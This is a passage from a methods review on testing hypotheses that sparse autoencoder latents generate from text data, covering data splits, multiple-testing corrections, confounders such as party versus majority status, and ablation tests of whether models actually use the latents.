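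Splitting the data leaves fewer texts for each step. People who build prediction models often recover some of this loss by swapping the parts and averaging the two results. Carlson advises against this when scoring descriptions, because a language model is unlikely to write the same description from a different part of the data. If its description is about unrequested charges for one half and rude staff for the other, an average of the two effects has no meaning.

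### Leaks

A split protects the test only if the two parts are separate. Upworthy used some headlines in more than one experiment, so a split by experiment can put the same headline on both sides. If one of those headlines did unusually well for a reason specific to it, it could help a latent get selected and then help the description pass the test. Movva and colleagues followed Batista and Ross in making sure that no headline appeared in both parts, and they urge other researchers to do the same. This filter would still miss headlines that differ by one word.

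Movva and colleagues took a similar precaution with the congressional speeches. They used at most five ten-sentence chunks from each speech, kept all chunks of a speech in the same part, and allowed only one chunk per speech in the held-out part. However, they split by speech and not by speaker, so the same senator can appear in both parts. If one senator speaks often and frequently mentions a local dam, a hypothesis about dams could pass the test without applying to the rest of the party. Splitting by speaker would test whether the hypothesis holds for other members. The Yelp data has the same problem, because a random split can put reviews of the same restaurant in both parts.

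The general rule is to split the data by whatever unit the claim should extend to, and to treat that unit as the independent observation when calculating uncertainty. In their study of protein latents, Jedryszek and Crook calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole proteins instead of single amino acids, because amino acids in the same protein are not independent.

Jedryszek and Crook's study also shows how information can leak through a description. They gave a language model stretches of protein on which a latent was active, along with nearby notes from SwissProt, a curated protein database. The model wrote a description such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", and they checked many of these descriptions against SwissProt. A description could therefore pass by repeating the notes given to the model. Of the 16 claims about biological context that they could test, 11 held up.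 They repeated the checks without the proteins shown to the model, and no verdict changed. When they excluded more proteins, two latents became untestable and a third fell below the threshold. The leak seems to have had little influence on the results.

Choosing settings on the held-out data also leaks information from the test into the search. The best of several settings scores too high on average, just as the best of several descriptions does. If 20 SAE sizes all had a true AUC of 0.60, the highest AUC measured on 1,000 pairs could average as much as 0.63. Movva and colleagues avoided this by choosing sizes on validation pairs.

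Testing repeatedly on the held-out set is harder to prevent because it feels like ordinary diligence. A researcher might reword the five headline hypotheses that failed, annotate the held-out headlines again and find that one now passes. Each round of testing has up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive, so ten independent rounds have up to a 40% chance. The researcher can either divide the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses tried across all rounds or keep another set of texts in reserve.

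Movva and colleagues reused their held-out data in a minor way when comparing their results with earlier work. They identified the 15 significant headline hypotheses on the held-out pairs, then used the same held-out protocol to measure how much those 15 added to Batista and Ross's five. This can't have mattered much, because the combined AUC was 0.70, barely above the 0.69 that all 20 of Movva and colleagues' hypotheses, including the five that weren't significant, reached without Batista and Ross's.

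The choice of what to test can also depend on earlier results. Jedryszek and Crook first compared their most and least stable latents at matched activation frequencies and found no difference in interpretability. They later tested rarer latents, where a separate measure based on labels had suggested that stability would matter, and found the effect reported earlier. They disclose this history, which readers could not have detected from the final numbers, and warn that they chose the range behind their figures knowing where stability helps.

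### Testing every concept on the main sample

Carlson's framework replaces the search with a very large number of tests. It takes its concepts from an SAE that someone else has already trained on outside texts. The SAE used in the applications was trained on layer 12 activations of a Gemma model, with text from the Pile, a large public collection. A concept counts as present in an answer if its latent is active on at least one token. Because this codebook is fixed in advance, the interference that Egami and colleagues describe cannot arise. Carlson then tests every latent that is active at least once in the sample, without first selecting those that predict the target. One reason for skipping selection is that a treatment can strongly affect a concept that does little to predict who received the treatment.

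The main sample therefore does all the testing, and the texts set aside serve only for scoring the descriptions. What remains is the problem of the 495 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction would solve it by testing each of 10,000 concepts at a level of 0.05/10,000. Carlson considers this too strict for exploration. A researcher with a hundred real findings can tolerate a few false ones, so the framework limits the chance of $k$ or more false discoveries:

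$$\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ false discoveries})\le\alpha$$

Statisticians call this probability the $k$-familywise error rate. Bonferroni controls it for $k=1$. A simple way to control it for larger $k$ is to test each of $p$ concepts at level $k\alpha/p$. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most $k\alpha$, so the probability of $k$ or more is at most $\alpha$. For 10,000 concepts, moving from $k=1$ to $k=5$ lowers the required z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, from 4.56 to 4.21.

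This simple rule has to allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests. Carlson instead estimates the relationship from the data, which matters because many latents overlap. Let $X_{ij}$ be participant $i$'s contribution to the estimated effect on concept $j$. In an experiment that treats half the participants, $X_{ij}$ is 2 if a treated participant's answer contains the concept, −2 if an untreated participant's answer contains it, and 0 if the concept is absent. The average of these values estimates the difference between the groups. To find out how large the test statistics could get by chance, the procedure computes

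$$t^{*}_j=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_j\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $\bar X_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the contributions, and $\xi_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Subtracting the mean removes any real effect. Each participant's draw is used for all concepts, so two latents that are active on the same answers get similar values of $t^{*}_j$. The procedure records the $k$-th largest absolute value among all concepts, then repeats the calculation many times with new draws. The threshold is the value that this recorded value exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.

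Concepts whose real statistics exceed the threshold count as discoveries. If there are at least $k$ of them, the procedure computes a new threshold from the remaining concepts plus $k-1$ of the discoveries, in case that many are false. It uses the strictest threshold that any choice of those $k-1$ would give. Because most of the discoveries are left out, the new threshold is usually a little lower and may admit more concepts. The procedure repeats this until it finds no new ones.

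Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even when there are far more concepts than participants, on the condition that $k$ stays small. Apart from a factor for extreme values, the proof needs the following ratio to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows:

$$\frac{k^8\log^5(pn)}{n}$$

For 758 participants and 5,420 concepts, the ratio is about 1,000 even with $k=1$. This ratio gives little reassurance about samples of this size, though it doesn't estimate the error in a particular dataset.

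A placebo test is more informative. The researcher assigns fake treatments at random, independently of the answers, so every discovery is false. The researcher then runs the procedure with larger and larger values of $k$. If the number of discoveries far exceeds $k$, the guarantee has begun to fail. In one of the experiments described below, with 879 participants, $k$ could exceed 1,700 before this happened, so $k=5$ seems safe there.

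### Results from economics experiments

Carlson reanalysed three published studies in which economists had collected written answers or other texts. The first, by Andre and colleagues, contained two relevant experiments. If the guarantee holds, $k=5$ allows up to four false discoveries, and the last column of the table shows the largest share of discoveries that could therefore be false.

| Experiment | Texts analysed | Concepts tested | Discoveries, $k=1$ | Discoveries, $k=5$ | Four as a share |
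|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2% |
| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| Tweet about opposing police cuts | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 3% |

In the first experiment, some participants read an expert's account that blamed inflation on demand built up during the pandemic. A day later they wrote their own explanations. Andre and colleagues had coded the answers by hand for 16 factors, and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points and mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9. The SAE showed a similar increase in a latent described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending". No latent specific to energy became less common, but several for the war in Ukraine and for international actors did, which suggests that participants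 turned from global causes to domestic ones. The SAE also found increases that the hand coding had missed, including in words about greed and phrases about Joe Biden taking office. Carlson suggests that the expert's account reinforced domestic explanations that people already believed.

In the second inflation experiment, participants read a news article of their choice about inflation, while a control group read about tourist attractions in Miami. With $k=1$ there were only three discoveries, and none offered much insight. One was described as "a" or "an" before "result". With $k=5$ there were 17, including supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages. The original analysis had not recorded labour shortages.

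Bursztyn and colleagues ran the tweet experiment described earlier, about a campaign against defunding the police. With $k=1$, all five discoveries concerned articles or the *Washington Post*. With $k=5$, the list also included academic credentials and scholarly authority, up by nearly 10 percentage points, and being persuaded by arguments, up by just over 7. Bursztyn and colleagues had needed additional experiments to examine whether credibility and persuasion mattered.

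In the third study, Noy and Zhang gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task, which raised the quality grades of their work by 18%. Carlson looked at the 138 emails written by managers and human resources staff to see what had changed. ChatGPT led to more uses of "I hope this email finds you well", more reassuring and empathetic language, and fewer exclamation marks and informal words. These differences may explain the higher grades, but Carlson didn't test whether they do.

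The number of discoveries overstates the number of distinct findings. In the email study, for example, three latents responded to the same "I hope this email" greeting. The guarantee also covers only the latents, not their descriptions, which need the direct test described earlier. And it depends on a meaningful null hypothesis. In a fourth application, Carlson analysed 428 answers to a question about what causes inflation and made 186 discoveries, but the null hypothesis was that a concept never appears in anyone's answer, which a single genuine appearance is enough to refute. The useful result was an estimate of how common each concept is. For instance, over a third of the answers expressed uncertainty or ignorance, a category that the original study had not coded.

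Carlson argues that the framework leaves researchers little room to choose a convenient result. They still choose the SAE, the layer and $k$. In the fourth application, Carlson also removed the more common half of the latents to screen out general features of grammar. Carlson doubts that trying several SAEs would help researchers get the result they want, because SAEs for different models tend to learn some of the same features. This is less certain because Paulo and Belrose found that even the random seed changes which latents an SAE learns. Researchers can remove this doubt by registering their choices before they see the data, which Carlson recommends but did not do for the inflation experiments.

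### Which remedy detects more

Both remedies make it harder to detect real effects, one by raising the threshold and the other by using less data for each step. To see which remedy makes detection harder, suppose that only one of 10,000 concepts has a real effect, and that its z-score on all the data has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the researcher tests all 10,000 concepts on all the data with the Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 4.56, and the real concept has a 67% chance of exceeding it.

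If the researcher instead splits the data in half, the expected z-score in each half is $5/\sqrt{2}=3.54$. The researcher searches the first half and keeps the 20 concepts with the largest z-scores. By chance, about 20 of the 10,000 unaffected concepts will exceed 3.09, so the real concept must score about that much to make the list, which has a 67% chance of happening. Only the 20 kept concepts are tested in the second half, so the threshold drops to 3.02, and the real concept has a 70% chance of passing. The probability that it succeeds in both halves is 0.67 × 0.70, or 47%.

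The lower threshold in the second half is less of an advantage for splitting than it looks, because the concept must first pass an equally high threshold in the first half. Keeping more or fewer than 20 concepts doesn't help. The overall chance is 46% with either 10 or 50. The table gives the results for other effect sizes.

| Expected z on all data | Test all 10,000 on all data | Survive the search on one half | Pass the test on the other half | Succeed at both |
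|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 40% | 42% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 70% | 47% |
| 6 | 92% | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 94% |

The gap widens when there are many real effects. If 100 of the 10,000 concepts have an expected z-score of 5, testing everything finds 67 of them on average. A search that keeps 20 concepts finds about 14, because only those 20 are tested on the second half of the data. Keeping 200 raises this to 38. Allowing a few false discoveries increases the advantage of testing everything. With one real effect and $k=5$, the simple threshold of 4.21 raises the chance of detection from 67% to 78%.

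These figures favour Carlson's approach, but they rest on assumptions that do not always hold. The outside SAE must have a latent for the real concept, and that latent must measure the concept as well as one trained on the researcher's own texts would. The comparison also treats the two tests as equivalent, although HypotheSAEs tests descriptions and Carlson's framework tests latents.

Splitting also gives better estimates of effect size. In the example with an expected z-score of 5, the real concept counts as a discovery only when its z-score exceeds 4.56. In those cases its z-score averages 5.5, so the published effect is about 11% too large. With an expected z-score of 4, it is 30% too large. Correcting for multiple tests limits false discoveries but does not remove this bias. Carlson's confidence intervals account for the selection, but with a threshold of 4.56 they extend 4.56 standard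 errors either way, compared with the usual 1.96. Estimates from the held-out half do not have this bias, as long as the researcher reports all 20 and not just those that pass.

The better method often depends on the size of the dataset. Splitting 138 emails would leave 69 for the search, far too few to train an SAE and hardly enough to choose among thousands of latents. For a dataset that small, and for most surveys and experiments with a few hundred texts, a pretrained SAE with a correction for multiple tests is better. Ten times as many texts would raise an expected z-score of 5 to nearly 16. Both methods would then almost certainly detect the effect, so the loss of power from splitting would hardly matter. For tens of thousands of reviews or speeches, splitting is usually better, because the researcher can train an SAE on the subject, read the texts freely and test the final descriptions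 directly.

Carlson also shows how to convert the guarantee from a limit on the number of false discoveries into a limit on their proportion. In the first inflation experiment, a limit of 10% would let the researcher add the 13 next strongest concepts to the 162, because even if all 13 were false, there would be at most 17 false discoveries out of 175, including the four already allowed. In the experiment with news articles, the same limit would leave no discoveries, because four false ones out of 17 would be 24%.

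The most powerful design is to search in one dataset and test in another. If the 20 hypotheses come from an earlier study, the researcher can test them on all the new data with a threshold of 3.02, and an effect with an expected z-score of 5 has a 98% chance of passing. A separate dataset can also expose flaws that affect the whole original dataset, which neither splitting it nor using a stricter threshold can detect.

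## Checking for confounders and shared flaws in the data

Splitting a dataset at random guards against chance patterns, but anything wrong with the whole dataset is also wrong with both parts.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 restaurant reviews are about airport restaurants and average 2.5 stars, while the other 800 average 4.0. Luggage is mentioned in 100 of the airport reviews but only 20 of the others. Within each group, reviews that mention luggage have the same average rating as those that don't. But across all 1,000 reviews, those that mention luggage average 2.75 stars and the rest average 3.83. Location is a confounder because it influences both the concept (mentioning luggage) and the target (the rating), which makes them correlated even though neither affects the other. A random half of the reviews will show roughly the same gap of 1.1 stars, so the hypothesis will pass the held-out test.

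The hypothesis is true of these reviews, but it misleads anyone who concludes that customers with luggage are harder to please or who applies it to a town without an airport.

### Party or office

The strongest Republican marker in HypotheSAEs (+0.30) is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which members of Congress say when they want their chamber to do something without a vote, such as letting a committee meet. The speeches date from 2005–07, when Republicans held the majority in both chambers and ran the proceedings. The phrase may therefore indicate who was in charge rather than what Republicans believed.

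This reading is an inference, but other results from Movva and colleagues fit it. Committee hearings (+0.18) and the scheduling of votes (+0.17) were also Republican markers, and the majority party largely arranges both. Criticism of government policies (−0.29) was a Democratic marker, as it might be for any party in opposition. BERTopic, which finds its candidates differently, also returned requests for unanimous consent (+0.32). Agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out the confounder, because both used the same speeches.

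### A fault in the headline experiments

The Upworthy headlines came from randomised experiments, which should have prevented confounding by the time of day or the type of visitor. In a correction to the paper that introduced the archive, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report that randomisation probably failed in 7,004 tests (22% of the total) run between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. They suspect a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired, then switched to another, so one headline might have gone to morning visitors and another to evening visitors.

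According to Matias (2024), two outside researchers discovered the fault when they noticed that versions in the same test had received unequal numbers of viewers. Matias and his collaborators then plotted the imbalance over time and saw that it began in June 2013 and ended in January 2014. Comparing the Upworthy Research Archive's exploratory and confirmatory datasets would have hidden this pattern, because both were drawn at random from every week and so should contain the faulty period in about the same proportion.

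Movva and colleagues removed about 28,000 rows from that period before building their headline pairs. Other teams that had already published findings based on the full archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Matias attributes this to the small share of affected tests. Another possible reason is that the order in which the cache showed the headlines was probably unrelated to their wording, so the fault would mostly have added noise rather than favoured one kind of headline.

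### Putting covariates into the selection step

A covariate is a recorded property of each text, such as the restaurant's location, that the researcher wants to hold constant. Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of two collections of bills came up earlier, add covariates to the step that selects latents and leave the SAE unchanged. Their main method sorts the texts into groups by covariate. For each text $i$ in group $g_i$, it subtracts the group's average from the value of every latent $m$ and from the target:

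$$\tilde z_{i,m}=z_{i,m}-\bar z_m^{(g_i)},\qquad \tilde y_i=y_i-\bar y^{(g_i)}$$

The Lasso then predicts $\tilde y$ from $\tilde z$. A three-star rating becomes +0.5 if the review is about an airport restaurant and −1.0 if it is not. A latent for luggage no longer predicts anything, because ratings within each group don't depend on luggage. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups so large groups don't dominate the selection.

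This approach assumes that a concept's effect has the same direction in every group. If a concept is associated with high ratings at airports and low ratings elsewhere, the two effects can cancel out. Xu and colleagues' second method handles such reversals by giving each latent an extra coefficient for each covariate, so the Lasso can select a latent that matters in only one group.

The table gives F1 scores for both methods on bills where the correct differences were known. In the first two columns, the goal was to find differences within social policy. In the third, five subtopics belonged to one collection before 2011 and to the other afterwards. The last row gives a rough upper limit, using a language model that was given examples of each true difference.

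| Selection method | Social policy equally common in both | Social policy rare in one collection | Direction reverses in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Group averages subtracted | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Averages subtracted, small groups weighted up | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Extra coefficients for covariates | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Examples of the true difference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

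Each method helps only with the problem it was designed for, so researchers must judge in advance whether a reversal is likely. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that reversals are rare in practice. Simply showing a language model sample texts labelled with their covariates did not work, and scored 0.08 when social policy was rare in one collection.

The evidence from real data is thin. Xu and colleagues applied the weighted method to the congressional speeches and to transcripts of maths lessons, and asked experts to rate the hypotheses' helpfulness on a five-point scale. Hypotheses found only by the weighted method averaged 3.10, against 2.50 for those found only by the plain Lasso. Each average comes from ten ratings, two for each of five hypotheses, so the difference is six points in total.

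For the speeches, the covariate was whether a passage discussed policy or only procedure. Three of the weighted method's ten hypotheses were still about procedure, including one about requests for unanimous consent. Subtracting group averages adjusts for any tendency of one party to give more procedural speeches, but Republicans may still make most of the requests among those speeches.

To separate party from office, researchers would need to compare Republicans and Democrats with the same majority status. In 2005–07 this was impossible because all Republicans were in the majority and all Democrats were in the minority. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and no method of adjustment can correct for it. Excluding party leaders and committee chairs would be a partial check, since they probably make many of the procedural requests.

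Covariates also belong in the held-out regression, because if the luggage hypothesis still reaches the final list, it will pass a test that leaves out location. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't discover which covariates matter, correct for missing ones or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim.

### Confounders that only the text reveals

Sometimes nobody recorded the confounder, but the text contains it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people share more news articles when reading on a phone than on a computer. An article's topic may influence both the choice of device and the decision to share. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses SAE latents to adjust for such confounders.

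The researchers train an SAE with 128 latents on text embeddings, then use the Lasso to select latents that predict the treatment, here the device. A statistical test on separate data checks whether the remaining latents add any information about the treatment. If so, the Lasso selects more latents. The researchers then estimate the effect with either matching or double machine learning. Matching compares treated and untreated texts with similar latent values and discards texts that have no counterpart. Double machine learning fits one model to predict the treatment and another to predict the outcome, then combines them.

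Zhong and colleagues used real texts but simulated the treatment and the outcome, so they knew the true effect was 2. In the table, the newsgroup posts have one confounder, whether the post is about computers. The EU laws have five topic labels as confounders, and a law can have several labels. Bias is the average error of the estimates.

| Method | Bias, newsgroup posts | Treated posts kept | Bias, EU laws | Treated laws kept |
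|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.153 | all | 0.286 | all |
| Topic model, matching | 0.115 | 2.2% | 0.034 | 20.9% |
| All SAE latents, matching | 0.036 | 0.29% | 0.034 | 0.25% |
| Selected SAE latents, matching | 0.031 | 15.3% | 0.031 | 0.42% |
| All SAE latents, double machine learning | 0.048 | – | 0.132 | – |
| Embeddings, double machine learning | 0.187 | – | 0.291 | – |

On the newsgroup posts, the SAE latents removed most of the bias and did better than the topic model. Adjusting with the embeddings directly was worse than not adjusting at all. On the EU laws, matching with the SAE latents left about as much bias as matching with the topic model, but kept fewer than 200 of roughly 40,000 treated laws. That was enough in a simulation where the effect was the same for every text, but in real data, so few laws could easily be unrepresentative.

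Double machine learning with SAE latents left almost half of the bias on the EU laws. Its 95% confidence intervals also did not contain the true effect in any simulation on either dataset. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some combinations of topics had too few treated or untreated laws to compare.

SAE latents have readable descriptions, so a researcher can check whether the adjustment makes sense. When the confounder was religion, for example, the most frequently selected latents included one for Bible references. If the selected latents were unrelated to any plausible confounder, the researcher would have reason to distrust the estimate.

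In these simulations the treatment was separate from the text. Adjustment is harder when the treatment is a concept in the text itself, because the embedding and the latents contain that concept too. Holding the embedding constant then leaves hardly any variation in the concept to study. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, according to Wibisono and Wang (2026) in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. Tierney and colleagues also point out that properties of a text are often linked, as when angry reviews contain profanity.

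### What random assignment leaves open

Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, so even when the randomisation works, its experiments can't separate the effects of a headline's different properties. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021) shows that unmeasured properties can confound the effect of the measured one.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* that Upworthy's editors tested packages of a headline, an image and sometimes a short description, so more than the headline could vary. Few tests covered all combinations of headlines and images. Movva and colleagues' rule for pairing headlines allows the two to have different images. Headlines that mention photography did especially well (+0.26), but editors may have given them better photographs. The archive records which packages shared an image, so researchers could check this by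 comparing only headlines with the same image.

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, designed a way to discover influential properties of texts and estimate their effects in the same study. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists five conditions under which their approach identifies causal effects:

1. The treatment a person receives depends only on the text assigned to that person.
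2. Any other influences on the response, including unmeasured properties of the text, are independent of the measured properties.
3. Every combination of the measured properties has some chance of occurring, whatever the unmeasured properties are.
4. The researcher assigns texts at random.
5. No measured property is completely determined by the others.

Random assignment guarantees only the fourth. The second is the hardest to satisfy with headlines that editors wrote to attract clicks. For example, one of the studies that Matias lists found that longer headlines get more clicks. Suppose short headlines win 15 percentage points less often than long ones, and 80% of headlines with a question are short, compared with 30% of the others. Headlines with a question would then win 7.5 points less often even if readers didn't mind questions. HypotheSAEs' separation score for questions was −0.12,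 so under these assumptions length could account for more than half of it. The joint regression doesn't correct for this, because it holds constant only the other 19 concepts on the list, which don't include length.

Wibisono and Wang instead define the effect of a property as how much the average outcome would change if texts that strongly display the property became more common. Their method searches for the property with the largest effect, and researchers can restrict the search to properties that a writer could change, such as the style of a course description but not its subject. This definition avoids comparing texts that never occur, but the estimate can still include the effects of whatever tends to accompany the property. The estimate suits an editor who wants to know what kind of headline to commission, but an editor deciding whether to turn a finished headline into a question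 needs the effect of the question alone.

### Four checks after the held-out test

The easiest check is to add covariates to the held-out regression and look at the result within each group. Researchers should list plausible confounders before they see the hypotheses, while it is still easy to be impartial. These might include location, price range and year for the restaurant reviews, and should include length and image for the headlines.

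The second check is to split the data by time or source instead of at random. A consumer group could search for hypotheses in reviews from some cities and test them on reviews from others. Comparing results from different months might have exposed the faulty period in the Upworthy data. This check works only if the suspected confounder varies between the parts. Splitting the 2005–07 speeches by year would not separate party from office, because Republicans held the majority throughout.

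A new dataset can provide the missing variation. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in January 2007, so "I ask unanimous consent" should become a Democratic marker in speeches from the next two years if it reflects being in the majority, but remain a Republican marker if it reflects something lasting about Republicans.

For headlines, the new data should come from another publisher and a later period. The Upworthy archive covers only that site's readers between 2013 and 2015, and other publishers have since imitated its style. Upworthy's staff also believed that the audience changed from one test to the next, depending on which articles were popular that day. An effect that fails to replicate may therefore still have been real for those readers at that time.

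The check that takes the most work is an experiment that varies only the named concept. A researcher could test the headline "Her neighbours built her a new porch" against "Why did her neighbours build her a new porch?", with the same image. Even in this pair, the second version also leads readers to expect an explanation. It helps to write several versions of each headline and have people who don't know the hypothesis check whether they differ in tone, length or meaning.

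Language models can produce such versions in large numbers. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use SAEs to propose a property and to steer a model into writing texts that vary in it. They warn that controlling this variation takes care. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model generate the texts, then use the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for the text's other properties.

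An experiment like this needs many viewers. About 1.5% of Upworthy's viewers clicked on the package they saw. A researcher would need about 100,000 viewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative change in that rate. The average Upworthy package had about 3,600, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison across nearly 30 articles. Using many articles also makes a quirk in the wording of one pair less likely to determine the result.

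## Testing whether the model uses the candidate concept

An experiment on headlines shows how readers respond to a concept, whereas the claim about the booking site is that its language model predicts fewer stars because a review mentions an unrequested charge. Researchers could train an SAE on that model's activations and find a latent that is active on 95% of held-out reviews with this complaint and on almost no others, yet the latent may have no influence on the predicted rating.

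To see why, suppose the model's last step computes the rating as a constant plus the weighted sum $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. A latent with the value $z$ and the decoder column $f$ adds $zf$ to the activation, so it adds

$$z\,(w\cdot f)$$

to the rating. If $w$ and $f$ are perpendicular, this is zero, however accurately the latent tracks the complaint. Language models represent far more about a text than any one output requires, so latents like this are probably common.

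### One activation, two outputs

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used unsupervised discovery and then intervention to study PolarBERT, a physics model. PolarBERT processes light pulses recorded by the sensors of IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses the pulses from one event into an activation of 256 numbers, and a small network called a head turns this activation into an estimate of the neutrino's direction. The head receives no other input, so information can't reach it by another route when researchers edit the activation.

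The events are simulated, so their true directions are known. The concept labels come from the pulses. Some pulses carry an auxiliary flag, which means the detector did not fully digitise them and they are more likely to be noise. An event counts as clean if flagged pulses make up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total charge, a measure of brightness. It counts as auxiliary-dominated if they make up more than 90% of its pulses and more than 80% of its charge.

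Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million events into five parts. They trained the SAE on 75% and used 10% to choose its size and sparsity, without any concept labels. They searched for latents in another 7%, retested them on 6%, and kept the last 2% for interventions.

The three grades for a latent were candidate, validated and causal. A candidate latent is associated with a concept in the discovery data. A validated latent shows the same association in the test data, including among events matched on pulse count, total charge, number of unflagged pulses and true direction. A causal latent is a validated latent that also changes the output of a particular head when researchers edit it.

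### From 1,024 latents to three

The SAE had 1,024 latents, of which an average of 16 were active per event. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues list the 13 leading latents for the two concepts, seven for clean events and six for auxiliary-dominated ones. They rejected nine, including latent 946, which shows why reading the top examples is not enough. Clean events were 15 times as common among the 1% of events on which it was most active as in the whole sample, but after matching, its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

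The table shows the other four. The column "AUC after matching" gives the lowest AUC on matched test events.

| Latent | Concept | AUC, discovery | AUC, test | AUC after matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | Validated |
| 1006 | Clean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 | Validated as secondary |
| 195 | Auxiliary-dominated | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | Validated |
| 973 | Clean | 0.56 | 0.56 | – | Not validated |

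Latent 1006 missed the threshold of 0.75 for a primary candidate, but its result held after matching. The result for latent 195 is less secure than its scores suggest. The number of unflagged pulses almost determines whether an event is clean or auxiliary-dominated, so matching on that number left no usable pairs. The same lack of overlap made it impossible to separate party from office in the speeches. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained three more SAEs with different seeds. A counterpart of latent 640 passed every control in two of them, but no counterpart of latent 195 did.

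Among clean events, latent 640 separated bright from dim ones with an AUC of 0.82, so the researchers narrowed its description from "clean events" to "bright, clean events." They then added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, which raised latent 195's activation and lowered latent 640's, as expected from their descriptions.

For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes on all 256 numbers. A probe could tell events with large direction errors from events with small ones with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed validation for this. They also fitted k-sparse probes, which use only $k$ latents. They chose these latents on the discovery data, refit the probe and scored it on held-out events. The best single latent accounted for 36% of the variation in how long an event lasted, and all latents accounted for 78%. Reaching nine tenths of the full set's score took 32 latents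 for duration and 128 for how closely the light followed a straight line. When information is spread across this many latents, removing one leaves most of it in place.

A much simpler method that uses no labels performed almost as well as the SAE. The tenth principal component of the activations (one of the perpendicular directions along which they vary most) identified clean events with an AUC of 0.85 and auxiliary-dominated events equally well.

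### Removing the validated latents

Ablation means removing a latent, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring how the output changes. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues first replaced the whole activation with its average to give a scale for comparison, which turned the estimated direction by 56°. They then removed latents one at a time and in groups. The larger groups contained every latent whose average activity fell or rose steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses, except latent 973.

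They repeated the edits with an uncertainty head, a second head they had trained on the same activations to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be. It predicts the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees.

| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 195 | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 640 and 1006 | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 latents more active on cleaner events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
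| 135 latents more active on auxiliary events | −0.01° | −0.09 |

None of the three validated latents was causal for the direction head, nor was either large group. Removing latent 640, which signals that an event is bright and clean, made the uncertainty head predict a larger error, as expected. A shift of 0.31 turns a predicted error of 10° into one of 14°. The result held in all four SAEs, with shifts between 0.19 and 0.61. Latent 195 was also causal, but its counterparts in two other SAEs fell below the threshold of 0.02, and the fourth SAE had no counterpart.

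The same latent can therefore be causal for one output and irrelevant to another, so anyone claiming that "the model uses this concept" has to specify the output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues expected the second result, because brighter and cleaner events are easier to reconstruct. They treat it as a positive control, which makes it unlikely that the direction head failed to respond just because the edits were too weak.

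Latent 973 had the opposite pattern. It had failed as a detector, but setting it to zero raised the direction error by 15° on bright clean events and by 11° on dim ones. A workflow that intervenes only on validated latents would have missed this effect.

To find what the direction head does use, the researchers also calculated which small changes to the activation affect its output most. One axis accounted for 98% of the head's total sensitivity, and no validated latent had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with this axis. They then trained four SAEs to preserve the head's output. These contained between 6 and 16 latents that affected the estimated direction, but none of them matched a concept the researchers had labels for.

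### Necessity and sufficiency

If removing a latent changes the output, the output depended on that latent for those inputs. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the latent, because another part of the network may supply the same information.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a pen to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on these prompts and found, for each of 16 names, a latent that was much more active when that name was the answer. Removing one such latent lowered the model's preference for its name by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) and hardly affected other prompts. When Munigety removed 15 of these latents at once, the model's average preference for the right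 name fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, which corresponds to favouring it over the wrong name by a factor of 28 instead of 41. The latents therefore contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, since the model still answered correctly 98% of the time.

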